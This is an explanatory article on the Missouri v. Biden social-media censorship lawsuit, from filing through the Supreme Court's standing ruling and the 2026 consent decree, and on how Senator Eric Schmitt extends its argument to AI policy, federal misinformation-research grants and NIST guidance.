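# Eric Schmitt's Missouri v. Biden lawsuit and its influence on Schmitt's views on AI policy

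## The lawsuit, from filing to consent decree

*Missouri v. Biden* was a federal lawsuit over whether the Biden administration violated the First Amendment by pressing social media companies to take down posts about COVID-19 and elections. Eric Schmitt, a Republican, filed it in May 2022 as attorney general of Missouri, a post he held from 2019 until he became a US senator in January 2023. He now draws on the case's account of government and platforms working together to judge AI policy. The plaintiffs lost in the Supreme Court in 2024, where the case was called *Murthy v. Missouri*, and ended the suit by settling with the Trump administration in March 2026.

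### When pressure becomes censorship

The First Amendment restricts the government, not private companies. A platform acting on its own can therefore remove, label, demote or allow users' posts, which is called content moderation, without raising a First Amendment problem. Government officials try to influence these decisions by emailing companies, forwarding lists of posts and complaining in press briefings, and companies sometimes comply although no law requires them to. Scholars call this informal pressure "jawboning". According to the Congressional Research Service, the term covers pressure from members of Congress as well as the executive branch. The legal question in Schmitt's case was when jawboning turns a company's decision into the government's own.

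The working answer comes from two U.S. Supreme Court decisions, *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963) and *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo* (2024). In *Bantam Books*, a state commission sent a book distributor official notices listing publications it found objectionable. The notices mentioned the commission's duty to recommend prosecutions and said that local police also had the lists. A police officer then visited to check, and the distributor pulled the books. The commission could not punish anyone and argued that it was only giving advice, but the Court held that the distributor had reasonably perceived a threat and had not complied voluntarily.

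The Supreme Court decided *Vullo* unanimously on 30 May 2024, four weeks before it ruled in Schmitt's case. Maria Vullo, New York's financial regulator, allegedly told executives at the insurance market Lloyd's that she would overlook unrelated infractions if they stopped insuring gun groups, especially the National Rifle Association. Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote that a plaintiff must plausibly allege conduct that "could be reasonably understood to convey a threat of adverse government action", made in order to punish or suppress speech. Lower courts consider four factors, none of them decisive alone: the official's words and tone, whether the official has regulatory authority, whether the recipient perceived a threat, and whether the official mentioned adverse consequences. An offer of leniency can also be coercive. Officials may criticise speech as forcefully as they like and urge others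 to shun it, so long as they do not use state power to back the request.

That test is harder to apply to a White House email, because Vullo could bring charges against an insurer, while a presidential aide has no comparable power over Facebook. Some of what the Missouri plaintiffs called threats was talk of changing antitrust law or Section 230, the 1996 federal law that shields online services from most liability for users' posts and for moderating them. Only Congress can change either. Still, the commission in *Bantam Books* lost even though it had no direct power to punish.

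### From complaint to injunction

Missouri and Louisiana filed their complaint in federal court in Louisiana on 5 May 2022. The following month they asked for a preliminary injunction, a temporary order pending trial. Five individuals joined the suit in August. Jayanta Bhattacharya, Martin Kulldorff and Aaron Kheriaty were doctors who had questioned lockdowns and mandates. Jim Hoft runs the news website The Gateway Pundit, and Jill Hines is a Louisiana activist against mask and vaccine mandates. All five alleged that platforms had removed or demoted their posts and that federal officials were responsible. By the *Third Amended Complaint* (2023), the long list of defendants included the Justice Department, two named FBI officials and the social media team lead of a branch of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC).

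At the start the plaintiffs had mostly public statements to go on. The case changed with discovery, when a court lets one side demand documents and testimony from the other. Judge Terry Doughty allowed extensive discovery before ruling on the injunction, and the record grew to more than 26,000 pages. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024) gives a fair sample. The White House's director of digital strategy, annoyed that Facebook had left a post up, wrote, "last time we did this dance, it ended in an insurrection." Another official told the company that the White House was considering its options. The CDC flagged example posts. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) forwarded other people's reports of election misinformation, typically noting that it would not reward or punish a platform for its response. The record contains support for both sides, and platforms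 sometimes told the White House that a post it had flagged broke no rule.

Schmitt had left for the Senate before any judge ruled. His successor, Andrew Bailey, was running the case for Missouri by July 2023 (The Washington Times, 2023). Bailey's successor, Catherine Hanaway, signed the settlement.

Doughty granted the injunction on 4 July 2023. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Louisiana's *Judgment* (2023) covered the FBI, the CDC, CISA, the surgeon general, the State Department and many White House staff, among others. It prohibited ten kinds of conduct, including some that involved no threat. Officials could not flag a lawful post for removal, encourage a platform to change its guidelines, ask afterwards what had happened to a post, or work with the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group, to get posts taken down. Eight exceptions allowed them to warn companies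 about crimes, security threats, cyberattacks, foreign election interference and posts that misled voters about how to vote, and to argue publicly for government policy. Doughty refused to let the plaintiffs sue on behalf of a wider class of users.

Doughty wrote in his accompanying opinion that the government "seems to have assumed a role similar to an Orwellian 'Ministry of Truth,'" a line that became famous. He began the passage by cautioning that the case was young and that the court was weighing only the plaintiffs' likelihood of success. The New Civil Liberties Alliance (2023), the law firm for some of the plaintiffs, quoted the fuller passage in its press release. Schmitt called the ruling "a huge win for the First Amendment and a blow to censorship", according to Fortune (2023).

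The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Louisiana, upheld part of the order that September and revised its own decision after a rehearing. It held that officials can become responsible for a company's choice through coercion or through "significant encouragement", which it defined as active, meaningful control over the decision. It found that the White House, together with the surgeon general's office, had likely done both, and so had the FBI. The CDC and CISA had significantly encouraged moderation but had not coerced anyone. The court dropped the State Department from the order and replaced Doughty's wording with a ban on coercing or significantly encouraging platforms to suppress protected speech, which made polite requests lawful again. *Senator Schmitt Statement on Victory in Fifth Circuit in Missouri v. Biden* (2023) described the result as a ban on "colluding with social media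 giants", a looser idea than either of the court's tests.

### Why the Supreme Court found no standing

The Supreme Court put the injunction on hold, took the case, and on 26 June 2024 reversed by six votes to three. Justice Amy Coney Barrett's opinion rests entirely on standing, the requirement that a plaintiff show an injury caused by the defendant that a court order can remedy. This was difficult to show because the plaintiffs had sued the government over posts that the platforms had restricted. They also wanted an order about future conduct, so past injuries counted only as evidence of future ones. Barrett wrote that they had to show a substantial risk that, in the near future, at least one platform would restrict at least one plaintiff's speech in response to at least one defendant.

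Justice Barrett first considered whether the government had caused the platforms' past restrictions on the plaintiffs' speech. Each plaintiff had to show that a particular official pressed a particular platform about a particular topic before that platform suppressed the plaintiff's speech on that topic, and most could not. The platforms had moderated COVID-19 posts since early 2020, and Facebook announced tougher rules in February 2021, before White House officials began talking to it. The doctors pointed to restrictions by Twitter and LinkedIn but relied on White House messages to Facebook, and there was no evidence that the White House had contacted LinkedIn. The two states cited one post by a Louisiana legislator but did not say when Facebook acted against it. Hoft blamed FBI warnings about hacked material for Twitter's action on a post about Hunter Biden, but his own declaration showed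 that Twitter had applied a rule against sharing intimate images and that the account belonged to his brother.

Hines came closest to showing standing. Barrett allowed that Hines might have one or two workable links between Facebook's restrictions and the White House or the CDC, but Facebook had begun limiting her pages in October 2020, before almost all of its communications with them.

Even so, Hines did not show that the government was likely to cause her harm in the future. When she joined the suit in August 2022, White House messages about COVID-19 misinformation had "slowed to a trickle". The CDC had stopped meeting with the platforms that March, and CISA had stopped forwarding reports by the middle of the year. Barrett also thought a court order would do little to help Hines, because the platforms were not parties to the suit and could keep enforcing their own rules. Facebook was still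 restricting Hines's vaccine posts in spring 2023, as the government wound down its pandemic response.

The majority and Justice Samuel Alito's dissent, which Justices Clarence Thomas and Neil Gorsuch joined, respond to each other most directly on this last step. The dissenters argued that platforms were still applying policies they had adopted under government pressure. Barrett answered, "That may be true," but held that an injunction against officials who had already stopped pressuring the platforms could not undo those policies. The plaintiffs also claimed a right to hear other people's censored speech. The majority rejected that theory as boundless because it would let any user sue over anyone's deleted post.

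The questions the Court left open matter as much for Schmitt's later arguments as the ones it decided. It never decided whether officials had violated the First Amendment, and in a footnote it declined to say whether the Fifth Circuit had used the right test. It did throw out the injunction, which came nearest to a finding against the officials, and the majority said many of Doughty's factual findings appeared to be clearly erroneous. Barrett also wrote that if the plaintiffs had sought money for past harm, tracing that harm to an official would have been "the whole ball game". Because they asked for an injunction instead, the decisive period was the months before the suit, which were quiet.

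After the loss, Schmitt conceded in *Senator Schmitt Statement on Murthy v. Missouri Ruling* (2024) that it was not the outcome he wanted, but he called the case "a huge win for Americans" because it had exposed the Biden administration's "censorship enterprise". This was his name for the alleged cooperation of agencies, platforms and outside groups to suppress speech. Because the ruling was about standing, it did not settle whether he was right, and his claim rests on what the emails show rather than on a final judgment.

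### What the consent decree requires

The case went back to Doughty, who in November 2024 allowed the plaintiffs to seek more documents to try to prove standing. The federal government then largely came to share the plaintiffs' view. On his first day back in office, 20 January 2025, President Donald Trump signed an executive order declaring that the previous administration had "trampled free speech rights". Bhattacharya withdrew from the suit to run the National Institutes of Health, one of the agencies he was suing, and Kulldorff withdrew to take a post in its parent department. The remaining parties signed a consent decree, a settlement that a court approves and can enforce as an order, on 23 March 2026. Doughty approved it on 25 March, as McFarland reported in *Biden-Era Social Media Censorship Lawsuit Ends* (2026).

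Paragraph 23 of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Louisiana's *Consent Decree* bars the surgeon general, the CDC and CISA from threatening social media companies with legal, regulatory or economic punishment to make them suppress protected speech, whether by deleting posts or by altering their algorithms. The agencies also may not "unilaterally direct or veto" a company's moderation decisions. Paragraph 16 sets the term at ten years. Paragraph 23 omits the White House and the FBI, which the Fifth Circuit thought had likely coerced platforms, but includes two agencies that court had cleared of coercion.

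The next three paragraphs narrow it further:

- Paragraph 24 leaves the agencies free to give companies information to use as they wish, and to call posts wrong or inaccurate, provided no threat comes with it.
- Paragraph 25 defines "Social Media Companies" as Facebook, Instagram, Twitter or X, LinkedIn and YouTube, and no others.
- Paragraph 26 confines the protection to the plaintiffs' own posts. For Missouri and Louisiana that means officials and agencies acting in their official capacity, so an ordinary resident of St. Louis gets nothing from it.

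No AI developer is on the list, though some of the companies behind those five services also build AI models. The decree covers only posts on the services, so it does not apply to a chatbot's answers. Paragraph 20 comes closest to addressing AI. In it, the parties agree that modern technology does not alter the government's duty to obey the First Amendment. Paragraph 21 adds that calling speech "misinformation" does not strip it of protection, and paragraph 22 binds "the Government" as a whole to the rule against threats. These three paragraphs are statements of principle that the court cannot enforce, because paragraph 28 limits enforcement to paragraphs 23 to 27.

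Enforcement is weak even there. A plaintiff who suspects a violation must first notify the agency and give it at least fifteen business days to fix the problem. If the agency does not, the judge may order it to remove or retract the offending statement and may declare the statement void. Paragraph 28 provides for no damages or fines. The judge also cannot make a platform restore a deleted post, because the platforms are not parties.

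### Schmitt's reading of the settlement

Schmitt announced the settlement a day before Doughty approved it. His office's release, *Schmitt Celebrates Historic First Amendment Victory in Landmark Missouri V. Biden Case* (2026), has the subheading "Settlement Concludes Federal Government Censored Americans' Protected Speech". That claim is hard to reconcile with paragraph 17 of the agreement, under which the settlement is not an admission on any issue of fact or law, or evidence that any allegation is true, "except as stated explicitly in the text".

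Even with that exception, the conclusion in Schmitt's subheading is President Trump's, from fourteen months earlier, and no court reached it in this settlement. The decree opens by quoting Trump's executive order, which accuses the previous administration of censorship, and the government signed the document. But the decree attributes the quotation with the words "As President Trump stated", and the parties then agree to "the terms set forth below". The background section likewise states that the plaintiffs "alleged" unlawful pressure and that they found evidence of what "they characterize as" a coordinated operation. The Justice Department (2026) put "Alleged" in the headline of its announcement, although Attorney General Pamela Bondi said outright in the same release that the Biden administration had coerced the companies.

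The rest of Schmitt's release is only partly accurate. One paragraph describes the injunction correctly, including its limit to the "plaintiffs' protected speech". Elsewhere the release says the decree forbids the agencies to pressure platforms, when it forbids threats of punishment, and Schmitt says it guarantees that the federal government cannot "deplatform protected speech they simply disagree with". Hanaway went further in the Missouri Attorney General's *Missouri Leads In First Amendment Victory*, which lists censorship of posts about COVID-19 and the 2020 election among the things the decree "acknowledges", although the decree presents this as the plaintiffs' allegation. Her statement also says the government will pay the plaintiffs' legal fees, whereas paragraph 30 lets them apply for fees and commits the government not to dispute that they prevailed.

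Schmitt's office calls the decree "the first concrete, operational limits" on how certain federal officials deal with platforms over protected speech, and that claim has some merit. The 2023 injunction was far broader, but the Supreme Court suspended it and then threw it out, whereas the decree is in force. Eugene Volokh, a First Amendment scholar, told McFarland that the plaintiffs got what they asked for and that courts generally grant relief only to the people who sue. He thought later plaintiffs could cite the decree, which would make it harder for the government to win, though the decree is not binding precedent. (Volokh sits on the New Civil Liberties Alliance's advisory board and represented the NRA in *Vullo*.) The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Missouri v. Biden, Consent Decree (2026)* quotes the Washington Post's editorial board, which took a similar view and praised an example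 that future litigants can "throw back in the government's face".

Techdirt's *The Missouri v. Biden 'Settlement' Is A Fake Victory* called the whole case a dud, and the Brownstone Institute, a think tank hostile to pandemic restrictions, dismissed the concessions as "decorative". The critics are right that the concessions are small. *Vullo* already forbids every official in the country to coerce a company into suppressing speech, and Volokh agreed that *Vullo* would have given the plaintiffs the precedent they needed had they proved standing. The decree adds only the clause on directing or vetoing moderation decisions and a way for a few named parties to return to the same judge without starting a new lawsuit.

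A second settlement followed within weeks and went further in some respects. Texas and two conservative media companies had sued the State Department for funding and promoting technology that they said throttled domestic news outlets. The *Consent Decree* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Texas, 2026), which the judge signed on 8 April, bars the department from funding or promoting fact-checking or media-rating tools intended to suppress Americans' protected speech, and from recommending that others use electronic tools to that end. Those terms run until January 2036 and cover the speech of Americans and domestic media outlets. They bind only the State Department, but they deal directly with software that sorts and suppresses speech, which the Missouri decree mentions only in its phrase about algorithms. But in July, Masnick (2026) reported in *Censorship Lawsuit Against Disinformation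 Researchers Dismissed* that a related suit against private researchers had been dismissed.

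## Schmitt's account of censorship and the laws Schmitt proposes

Schmitt's central claim is that officials may not get a company to do what the Constitution forbids them to do themselves. The Supreme Court unanimously endorsed that principle in *Vullo*. In a July 2023 statement carried by The Missouri Times, Schmitt said that "government does not get to outsource their censorship to social media companies". If an agency fined people for criticising vaccine mandates, a court would stop it. An agency that gets Facebook to delete the same criticism silences the same people, and in Schmitt's view, using a middleman should not make that legal.

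He also objects to the secrecy. People can read a law and challenge it, but someone whose post disappears after a private email usually does not know that an official was involved. While chairing an October 2025 hearing, Schmitt complained of an administration "working in secret through third parties," according to the Senate Commerce Committee's official record, *Shut Your App* (2026). The 2024 defeat gives this argument some support, since private pressure proved hard to trace even with thousands of pages of emails.

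Officials usually reply that they were fighting falsehoods. Senator Ted Cruz, the committee's chairman, answered this in a written statement that Schmitt entered into the record, citing the philosopher John Stuart Mill for the view that the remedy for bad speech is more speech. Schmitt's emphasis was slightly different, as he called free speech "not just instrumental" but an end in itself. That position is stronger because it does not depend on true posts spreading faster than false ones.

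The difficulty is that officials may lawfully try to persuade. Eugene Volokh told the same hearing that a police chief can ask a newspaper to hold a story that would help a suspect escape. But he gave two reasons to worry about requests made without an open threat. First, a regulated company may take a polite request as an order, much as an employee may take an employer's remarks about unions as a threat. Second, under the Fourth Amendment, police may use evidence that a roommate happens to find, but if they ask the roommate to rummage through someone's papers, the amendment applies even without a threat. Volokh suggested that something similar might hold for a standing system of flagging posts, though he did not present this as settled law. He thought Congress was the right body to limit systematic persuasion, which Schmitt's proposals try to do.

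### From "enterprise" to "industrial complex"

Schmitt's 2023 statement described the lawsuit as alleging a "vast censorship enterprise" between the federal government and social media companies. Two months earlier, his office's *Senator Schmitt Introduces Legislation Aimed at Stopping the Federal Government's Collusion* (2023) had used "censorship enterprise" for the same two parties. The phrase "censorship industrial complex" did not originate in the lawsuit.

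The other phrase covered more people. The journalists Matt Taibbi and Michael Shellenberger popularised it in 2023, after reporting on internal Twitter documents. In *AI For The People*, testimony to a Senate committee, Shellenberger (2023) described a complex of "government agencies and government contractors" with roots in the surveillance that followed the September 2001 attacks. He included university researchers and analysis firms that had received military research money, and he criticised a Stanford researcher for wanting platforms to limit the spread of disfavoured posts. His description covered much of what the industry calls trust and safety, meaning the company teams that set and apply rules against harmful use and the outside researchers who work with them.

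Schmitt's lawsuit and first bill had already addressed outside groups, but as channels for the government. Doughty's injunction in the lawsuit barred officials from working with the Stanford Internet Observatory to get posts removed, and the bill covered nonprofits so that agencies could not route requests through them.

By March 2025 Schmitt's account gave these groups a larger role. He chaired a Judiciary subcommittee hearing entitled "The Censorship Industrial Complex", six weeks after the House Judiciary Committee had used the phrase for its own hearing. Zeale's *Schmitt accuses Biden admin of censoring free speech* (2025) quotes him blaming "an alliance of activists, academics, journalists, big tech companies, and federal bureaucrats" for building "a second state" outside constitutional limits. He still used the older phrase in a post on X that day. But the newer account is harder to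 defend legally, because activists, academics and journalists have First Amendment rights of their own.

### The dispute over researchers and nonprofits

Most of the hearing on 25 March 2025 concerned these outside groups. Mollie Hemingway, editor-in-chief of the conservative site The Federalist, testified that Stanford and the University of Texas had received large grants for disinformation research "for use by the censorship regime". According to MRC Free Speech America (2025), a conservative advocacy outlet, Schmitt told reporters afterwards that a government-funded network of nonprofits "still exists" and that he wanted to root out the money.

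Senator Peter Welch of Vermont, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, disputed the facts. In *Opening Remarks as Delivered*, Welch (2025) said that NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites for advertisers, had received only a few small federal grants. The first Trump administration had awarded them in 2020 to track Russian, Chinese and Iranian disinformation. He also challenged the claim that the government had censored 22 million tweets, saying researchers had reported only 2,980 to Twitter.

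These two figures measure different things. In his testimony, Shellenberger traces a figure of just under 22 million to the Election Integrity Partnership, a project of Stanford and three other groups, which counted that many posts as part of misinformation incidents in 2020. Counting a post does not remove it, so Welch was right that the larger figure does not measure censorship. But even the smaller number of reports, 2,980, would be a constitutional problem if officials had used threats to get the posts taken down.

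Mary Anne Franks, a George Washington University law professor whom the Democrats invited, called the complex a "myth" in *Written Testimony of Dr. Mary Anne Franks* (Franks, 2025). Franks argued that the government may express opinions, persuade others and fund work it favours, so long as it does not coerce anyone, and that private groups may criticise speech and urge companies not to carry it. Franks wrote, "Research, even when government-funded, is not censorship." Franks added that Republicans had used the phrase to shut down legitimate work, and pointed out that the Election Integrity Partnership had ended after lawsuits and congressional subpoenas.

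Senator Mike Lee of Utah replied that a group living on federal money becomes "a type of agent of the government". That goes too far as a general rule, since it would make many university laboratories agents of the government. Franks's examples don't fully answer the worry either. She cited a Supreme Court decision that lets the government fund speech favouring childbirth without funding speech about abortion, but paying for one side of a debate is different from paying a group to get the other side's posts removed. The important question is whether officials directed the removal requests or backed them with threats, and a grant alone doesn't show that they did either.

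In *Murthy*, the Court decided only that the plaintiffs lacked standing. Both critics misdescribed the ruling. Welch said the Court had found no merit in the claims, and Franks said it had dismissed the conspiracy theory "out of hand".

Schmitt made that correction himself at the Commerce Committee hearing on 8 October 2025, which he chaired in Cruz's place. Senator Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, had said the Court rejected the censorship allegations because the platforms kept exercising independent judgment. Schmitt replied that the case was decided on standing, "not on the merits". He was right about the holding, but the platforms' independence was a major reason the plaintiffs lacked standing.

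### When platforms act on their own

Schmitt also made a much broader claim in his opening statement at the October hearing, that Big Tech was censoring "long before" presidential jawboning and would probably continue long after. His examples of "pre-Biden censorship" included the platforms' suppression of the Hunter Biden laptop story, Google's ban on COVID-19 scepticism and Facebook's removal of posts questioning voter ID laws.

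Restrictions that began before Biden took office complicate the lawsuit's argument, because they support Barrett's point that the platforms had their own reasons to moderate.

It also conflicts with *Moody v. NetChoice*, which the Supreme Court decided on 1 July 2024, five days after *Murthy*. Florida and Texas had passed laws limiting how large platforms could moderate posts, and NetChoice, a technology trade group, challenged them. The Court sent both cases back because the lower courts had not examined everything the laws covered. To guide them, Justice Elena Kagan wrote for the majority that when Facebook or YouTube chooses which posts to put in its main feed and how to rank them, it is producing its own expression, as a newspaper does when it selects articles. She added that a state may not override those choices merely to get a better balance of views. On that reasoning, a platform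 that removes a post on its own initiative is exercising First Amendment rights, and the user has no First Amendment claim against it.

Justice Alito, joined by Justices Thomas and Gorsuch, agreed with the ruling's outcome but regarded Kagan's discussion of the feeds as non-binding. The majority did not decide how the First Amendment applies to every kind of service, or to feeds that respond only to a user's behaviour. Barrett, who joined the majority, asked in a separate opinion whether a company makes an expressive choice when it lets an AI tool decide what counts as hateful.

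The best reply on Schmitt's behalf is that *Moody* concerns legal rights, while his complaint is partly about power. A few companies can hide a view from most of the country, and people can reasonably call that censorship even when it is lawful. Thomas has suggested that some platforms might resemble telephone companies, which must carry everyone's calls. Kagan accepted that the government may enforce competition law to keep many sources of information available. These are respectable arguments for more competition, and perhaps for rethinking a legal shield that Congress chose to grant. But they do not make a platform's voluntary choices part of a government scheme, and by calling both censorship, Schmitt obscures the difference on which his lawsuit depended.

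### What the proposals would do

The first of Schmitt's three main proposals is the U.S. Senate's *Curtailing Online Limitations that Lead Unconstitutionally to Democracy's Erosion Act* (2025), or COLLUDE Act. Schmitt introduced it in May 2023 and again on 9 January 2025. It would take away a company's Section 230 protection if the company restricted "legitimate political speech" because of a private message from a government body, or from an outside group acting at the government's request. The message need not contain a threat, but it must go only to the company, so a public threat would not trigger the penalty. The bill exempts requests made to investigate crimes and a narrow set of military and intelligence matters.

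Suppose a state election office privately emails a platform to report a post alleging that its voting machines switch votes, and the post breaks the platform's own rules. Removing the post would now be risky, because someone could later argue that the company acted on the email. The company would be better off ignoring officials, which is what Schmitt wants, but it might also hesitate to enforce its own rules. A court would still have to find that the email caused the removal, and the plaintiffs in *Murthy* lost on the same kind of question.

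The penalty would fall on the company, not on the official who wrote to it. Even if the company lost its Section 230 protection, a person whose post it removed would still need a legal claim against it, such as breach of contract. The company would face a greater risk from lawsuits over other users' posts that it left up. The bill's text does not specify whether the company would lose protection for one post or for everything it hosts, or for how long. At a March 2026 hearing, Cruz warned that repealing Section 230 altogether could lead platforms to censor more to avoid litigation (Lima-Strong, *Transcript*, 2026). A company that lost protection under Schmitt's bill would have the same incentive.

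A separate clause of the bill, unrelated to government pressure, would require any company claiming Section 230's protection to prove that it had not created the disputed material. Section 230 now typically lets companies get lawsuits over such material dismissed early, according to the Congressional Research Service's summary of the bill, *COLLUDE Act* (2025).

Schmitt introduced the *Censorship Accountability Act* (2025) in the U.S. Senate the same day. It fits his principle better because it targets officials. The bill would let people sue executive-branch employees, other than the president and vice president, who deprive them of First Amendment rights. A court could make an official who loses pay the winner's legal fees. Americans have long been able to bring such suits against state officials, and Volokh urged Congress to allow similar suits against federal officials.

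The bill would remove one obstacle the plaintiffs faced in *Murthy*, because a plaintiff seeking money for past harm need not show a risk of future harm. The plaintiff would still have to trace the harm to a particular official and show an actual First Amendment violation, because the bill does not change the line between coercion and persuasion. Courts generally protect state officials from damages unless they broke clearly established law, and the bill does not rule out the same defence for federal employees.

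Neither bill appears to have left committee. LegiScan lists both as referred to committee on 9 January 2025, one to the Commerce Committee (*COLLUDE Act*, 2025) and the other to the Judiciary Committee (*Censorship Accountability Act*, 2025). Schmitt is the only sponsor listed for either.

The third proposal did get a vote. On 23 March 2024 the Senate rejected Schmitt's amendment to a government spending bill by 51 votes to 47, with every Republican who voted in favour and every Democrat against. The text, in the Congressional Record's *Udall Foundation Reauthorization Act of 2023* (2024), would have barred agencies from using that bill's money in three ways:

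- compiling lists that label Americans' speech as misinformation or disinformation
- sending such a list, or even a single post, to a platform to get speech removed on those grounds
- creating misinformation lists or ranking systems for news, or funding nonprofits and foreign governments to research or maintain them

An earlier draft in the Congressional Record (2024) had a clause about coercion. The version that reached a vote mentioned coercion only in its statement of purpose, and its operative terms also covered polite requests. Senator Dick Durbin of Illinois objected that this version would stop the government from speaking about Russian and Chinese disinformation. Durbin overstated the reach of the first two restrictions, which covered only the speech of US citizens and did not stop officials from publicly calling a claim false. His objection applied better to the third, which had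 no exception for research on foreign propaganda.

### Whether they would reach an AI developer

None of the three texts mentions AI. The COLLUDE Act applies to any "provider of an interactive computer service", a term that Section 230 defines broadly, and it has no size threshold. An AI company that hosts users' posts would fall under it, and a chatbot service plausibly would too. But Section 230 protects companies only from liability for material that someone else provided. If a chatbot generates the disputed words, its developer may have no protection to lose, though courts have not settled the question. The clause on the burden of proof could matter more, because a developer would have to prove that it had not helped to create an answer its own model generated, even if no official had ever contacted it.

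The Censorship Accountability Act places no duty on any company, but it could cover an official who threatened an AI developer over a model's answers, because it protects First Amendment rights in any medium. It would be hard to find someone with a right to assert. A developer might claim that the answers are its own expression, but a user who only wanted to read them would have trouble suing, because the Supreme Court was reluctant in *Murthy* to let listeners sue.

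The spending amendment also bound agencies. Its first two restrictions concerned citizens' speech, which does not include a chatbot's answers. Its third could have cut off federal money for a nonprofit building an AI system to rank news by reliability. Schmitt's later complaints about AI involve this kind of tool.

Other members of Congress have named AI directly. *Rep. Hageman Introduces Bill to Hold Federal Employees Accountable for AI Censorship* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Harriet Hageman, describes a House bill that would let people sue federal employees who coerce or merely encourage an AI provider to alter answers or training data because of a viewpoint. Cruz and Senator Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, have introduced the JAWBONE Act against government pressure on private speech, and NetChoice lists AI developers among those the act would protect.

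## How Schmitt applies that account to AI

Since February 2024 Schmitt has applied the lawsuit's argument to AI in posts on X and in questions at Senate hearings. He first addressed AI as a tool for finding and suppressing posts, then federal guidance about AI risk, and then chatbots' answers. Each step took him further from the facts of the lawsuit, in which officials had contacted platforms about posts they wanted removed.

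### Grants for misinformation tools

On 6 February 2024, Republicans on the House Judiciary Committee and its subcommittee on the "weaponization" of government published a report on the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds university research. They accused the NSF of spending nearly $40 million on AI tools that could censor posts far faster than people can, according to The Washington Times (2024). Schmitt responded on X that the Biden administration was "addicted to censoring Americans' speech". He called *Missouri v. Biden*, which the Supreme Court had not yet heard, "the most important free speech case in American history", according to NewsBusters' *Sen. Eric Schmitt Skewers Biden Admin for Being ‘Addicted to Censoring Americans’* (2024).

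The money came from an NSF programme on trust in online communication. In 2021 it gave twelve teams $750,000 each to develop an idea, and a year later gave six of them another $5 million each, as The College Fix's *NSF paid universities to develop AI censorship tools for social media* reports. The House report concentrated on four projects that together received $13 million. Schmitt and his allies have most often brought up Course Correct, WiseDex and the nonprofit Meedan's work. These projects differ widely in how close they come to removing anyone's posts.

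Course Correct, at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, received $5.75 million and did not remove any content. Its leader, the journalism professor Michael Wagner, explained the method in PBS Wisconsin's *Michael Wagner on Federal Research Grant Cuts at UW-Madison* (2025). The team looked for networks of people sharing a claim that might be false and checked whether at least three independent fact-checks or studies had found it untrue. If so, the team wrote an accurate message and bought advertisements to show it to people who had seen the false one. Wagner told The College Fix that the project "censors exactly no one". Answering a claim with an advertisement is very close to the remedy Schmitt recommends, more speech, though a taxpayer could still object to the government funding one side of an argument about vaccines or elections.

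WiseDex, at the University of Michigan, fits the House report's description better. Platforms have broad rules against harmful misinformation but miss many of the posts that break them. Resnick and Berinsky cite a sample in *WiseDex* in which Facebook had failed to label 29% of the misinformation in English and 70% of it in Spanish. They planned to turn the rules into a large database of specific claims, such as the claim that vaccines suppress the immune system. Crowd workers, helped by AI, would propose the claims, an expert would assemble the evidence, and a jury would judge it. Each entry would have search terms in several languages, so that a platform's staff could find matching posts and send them to human reviewers. The platform would then decide under its own rules whether to label, demote or remove the posts.

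That is federal money for making content moderation faster and more thorough, which someone who thinks platforms already remove too much has reason to dislike. But no official would have chosen the posts, and platforms could have ignored the tool. The feature most like pressure was a plan to publish "report cards" on how well platforms enforced their misinformation rules. Much of this may never have been built with NSF money. WiseDex received $750,000, and its detailed plan was a bid for the second round of funding. The House report's $13 million total is enough to include only two of the $5 million awards, which went to Wisconsin and Meedan.

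Meedan, which makes software for fact-checkers, received about $5.7 million for a project called Co-Insights. National Science Foundation's *Co-Insights* (2022) describes a platform on which community groups, fact-checkers and academics could work together. It included tiplines, to which people could forward a doubtful message and get a fact-check back. In a March 2025 thread on X, Schmitt called Meedan "a nonprofit building surveillance tools to monitor private WhatsApp messages", as quoted in The Federalist's *Sen. Schmitt Warns Federal Censorship Complex Is ‘Existential Threat’*. A tipline receives only what someone chooses to send it, although the person who wrote the original message may not have agreed. Meedan's *Co·Insights wins $5m from the National Science Foundation* also mentions a plan to crawl content specific to Asian American and Pacific Islander communities and use machine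 learning to detect controversy. Crawling is a form of monitoring, but it is not the same as reading private chats. Meedan was also due to join WiseDex's second phase, so it had some connection to moderation.

The Trump administration took up the complaint in April 2025, when the NSF terminated Wagner's grant. The foundation said it would no longer support research on combating misinformation "that could be used to infringe on protected speech rights". By the time The New York Times published *Trump Administration Cancels Scores of Grants* (2025), the foundation had cancelled more than 1,400 grants of all kinds, worth over $1 billion. None of the abstracts the newspaper reviewed called for censoring content, but researchers who help platforms remove posts are unlikely to describe their work that way. The WiseDex summary, for example, describes the project's aim as "more comprehensive, equitable,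 and consistent enforcement".

The lawsuit gives Schmitt reason to be suspicious of these grants, since the same administration was pressing platforms over the same subjects. But it offers no legal argument against them, because a grant for software that platforms may decline to use neither threatens the platforms nor controls their decisions.

### Misinformation in federal AI guidance

Schmitt next targeted the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal body that publishes voluntary guidance on AI risk. He raised it at a Senate Commerce Committee hearing on 8 May 2025, transcribed in *Winning the AI Race* (2025). He began by asking Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, what had gone wrong with regulation in Europe. Altman said that European users often had to wait months for new models because of a long approval process. Schmitt then asked about China's progress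 on models and chips.

He turned to speech only after that, in a question to Michael Intrator, head of CoreWeave, which runs data centres for AI. Schmitt said people in Europe were being arrested for things they posted, and he worried that AI might end up "policing" misinformation. He said NIST's latest voluntary standards listed the spread of misinformation as a risk. He argued that the right response to speech one disagrees with was "more speech", and asked how to keep Europe's approach out of the United States. Intrator talked about the difficulty of investing across many sets of national rules. Schmitt said he was asking about content, and Intrator replied that his company did not work at that level.

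Schmitt's description of the guidance is accurate but incomplete. The executive summary of the main document, NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), does not mention misinformation and describes the framework as voluntary and "rights-preserving". Schmitt was probably thinking of the companion guide on generative AI that NIST issued in July 2024. Its list of twelve risks includes "information integrity", which covers the use of AI in large-scale misinformation campaigns. Neither document requires developers to block opinions, and NIST cannot fine companies that ignore them.

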